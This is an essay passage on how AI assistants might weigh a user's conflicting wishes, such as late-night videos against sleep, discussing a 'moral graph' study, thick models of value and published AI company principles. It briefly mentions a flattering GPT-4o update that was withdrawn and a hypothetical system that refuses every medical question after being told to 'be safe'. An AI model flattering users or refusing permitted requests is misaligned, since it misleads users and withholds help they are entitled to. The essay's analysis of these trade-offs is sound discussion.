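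Some things an assistant might do are more paternalistic than others. Reminding the woman of what she said takes nothing away from her. If she set a lock and asked the phone to enforce it, enforcing it puts her earlier decision ahead of her later one. Locking the phone because its maker disapproves of late nights is the clearest case of paternalism, because it replaces her judgment with a stranger's. A ten-minute delay before she could dismiss her lock would give some weight to both of her decisions, but someone would have to choose ten minutes rather than two or sixty.

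A designer can't avoid the charge by leaving everything alone, either. Somebody decided that the next clip should start by itself. If the phone simply allows whatever she does next, it allows a choice that the app's designers worked hard to obtain.

### Asking which value is wiser

Perhaps "videos or sleep" is the wrong description of the conflict. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what she cherishes in a friendship.

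Their method uses a chatbot to ask people what they pay attention to in choices that matter to them, then records the answers on a "values card". The woman might discover that she stays up because it is the only hour when nobody needs anything from her, and that she wants to stop because being tired makes her short-tempered with people she loves.

Klingefjord and colleagues then ask which value is wiser. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B there. This might be because A clarifies what was important about B, or balances it with her other values. For the woman, a wiser value might be protecting some time for herself before she is exhausted. If she moved her free hour to nine o'clock, she could keep what she liked about the late nights and lose very little. The best thing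 about this approach is that it may lead to an answer that no weighting of videos against sleep would contain.

The researchers tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions. One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old is always at the computer and won't do his homework. About 97% of participants ended up with a values card. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought it was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

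This is still a ranking, but of values in a context instead of outcomes. Klingefjord and colleagues found the winning values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. It gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. The votes are also weaker evidence of wisdom than they seem, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. A good check would be to write an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction for every pair and see whether people still preferred the same value.

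The definition itself relies on a moral judgment. If Huckleberry Finn had turned Jim in and learned to live by his principle, he might have felt that he no longer needed his sympathy, and in his own view he would have become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues would presumably reply that his principle never balanced his sympathy "adequately" with his other values. That is true, but it is a moral judgment about Huck, and we can't derive it from his own sense of having learned something.

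The definition also concerns what one person considers wiser, whereas the graph records what a majority thinks about characters in stories. A phone that used the graph would give the woman other people's opinion of her values. The phone would be less paternalistic if it showed her the majority's favorite value as a suggestion and let her say whether it fits.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by all three researchers who ran the trial, develops this work into a broader argument for "thick models of value", which represent why people want things as well as what they choose. It argues that attempts to repair preference-based methods, including the use of meta-preferences, depend on unstated judgments from outside those methods. For example, somebody has to decide what "full information" is, or which choices to discard because a person was addicted.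 The paper argues that it would be more honest to state openly what can count as a value, much as a grammar states what can count as a sentence without telling anyone what to say.

Edelman and colleagues apply this to AI assistants. If a user says she is interested in healthy living, an assistant should find out what she means. Her answer may be about energy and joy in moving around and have little to do with improving her test results. They warn that an assistant that maximizes what people express will reinforce their impulses, and that one that infers their "true" values without constraints may project its own interpretation onto them.

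Edelman and colleagues' criticism of meta-preferences seems right, and it also applies to their own proposal. They want a system to distinguish values from other signals, such as tastes, passing fads and addictions. If the woman's delight in silly videos is a taste, it is excluded before anybody compares it with anything, so the definition of a value has already settled the priority question. Most people would accept this for an addiction. But a life with no room for tastes would be a poor one, and someone who thinks her pleasure should count will not agree that its type disqualifies it. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples, so we don't yet know how often the filter would remove something people want to keep.

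### Writing the principle down

AI companies already publish principles that bear on such conflicts. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people and not to encourage them to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter users in its Model Spec, and in October 2025 it added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

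Anthropic's test for reliance is whether a person would approve of it on reflection, which gives priority to an idealized meta-preference. A general rule against emotional reliance can give a different answer. For example, a housebound man might reflect carefully and be glad of his nightly conversations with a chatbot. A developer who discouraged them would be protecting him from something he endorses, although the conversations themselves might have shaped his judgment.

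One advantage of written principles is that anyone can read them and object, unlike the weights in a reward model. Principles can also give a company a reason to overrule its own data, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update that users had seemed to like. And a principle in ordinary language can cover situations nobody listed in advance.

Edelman and colleagues object that a principle without further structure leaves too much open. In their example, a system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system might supply them because the student wants to pass, refuse because the student needs to learn, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three could count as helpful, and the instruction gives no way to choose between them. If the system chooses badly, its developers may not be able to tell which word it misread.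 If they add "but be safe" after an accident, the system might refuse every medical question.

The objection is fair, but more structure would only partly answer it. A values card is also made of short phrases that a language model has to interpret. Ordinary language may even be safer for a model that has learned from millions of examples how people use words such as "helpful". The more serious difficulty for the woman is that a model could interpret "what she would endorse on reflection" correctly and still have no way to choose a response. Suppose she asks a chat assistant at midnight for ten more funny videos. It could send them, send them and mention the time, or remind her of what she said at noon and ask whether she still wants them. Which of these she would endorse depends on when she reflects.

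A company that answers this for her also answers it for everyone else who uses its model. A friend who is too strict or too indulgent affects a few people, who can argue back or find other friends, but a model with the same fault would affect millions at once. The company may also profit when people stay up late, or want to avoid blame when they do, and either motive could influence its judgment of what those people would endorse.

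A system could reduce the guesswork by letting people write part of the principle themselves. At noon, the woman could tell the assistant, "If I ask for videos after midnight, say no." Her instruction would be much better evidence of her wishes than a guess about her reflective self, and less paternalistic than a rule she had no part in. But at midnight she could tell the assistant to forget it, so the developer would need a rule for whether, and how quickly, people can withdraw such instructions.
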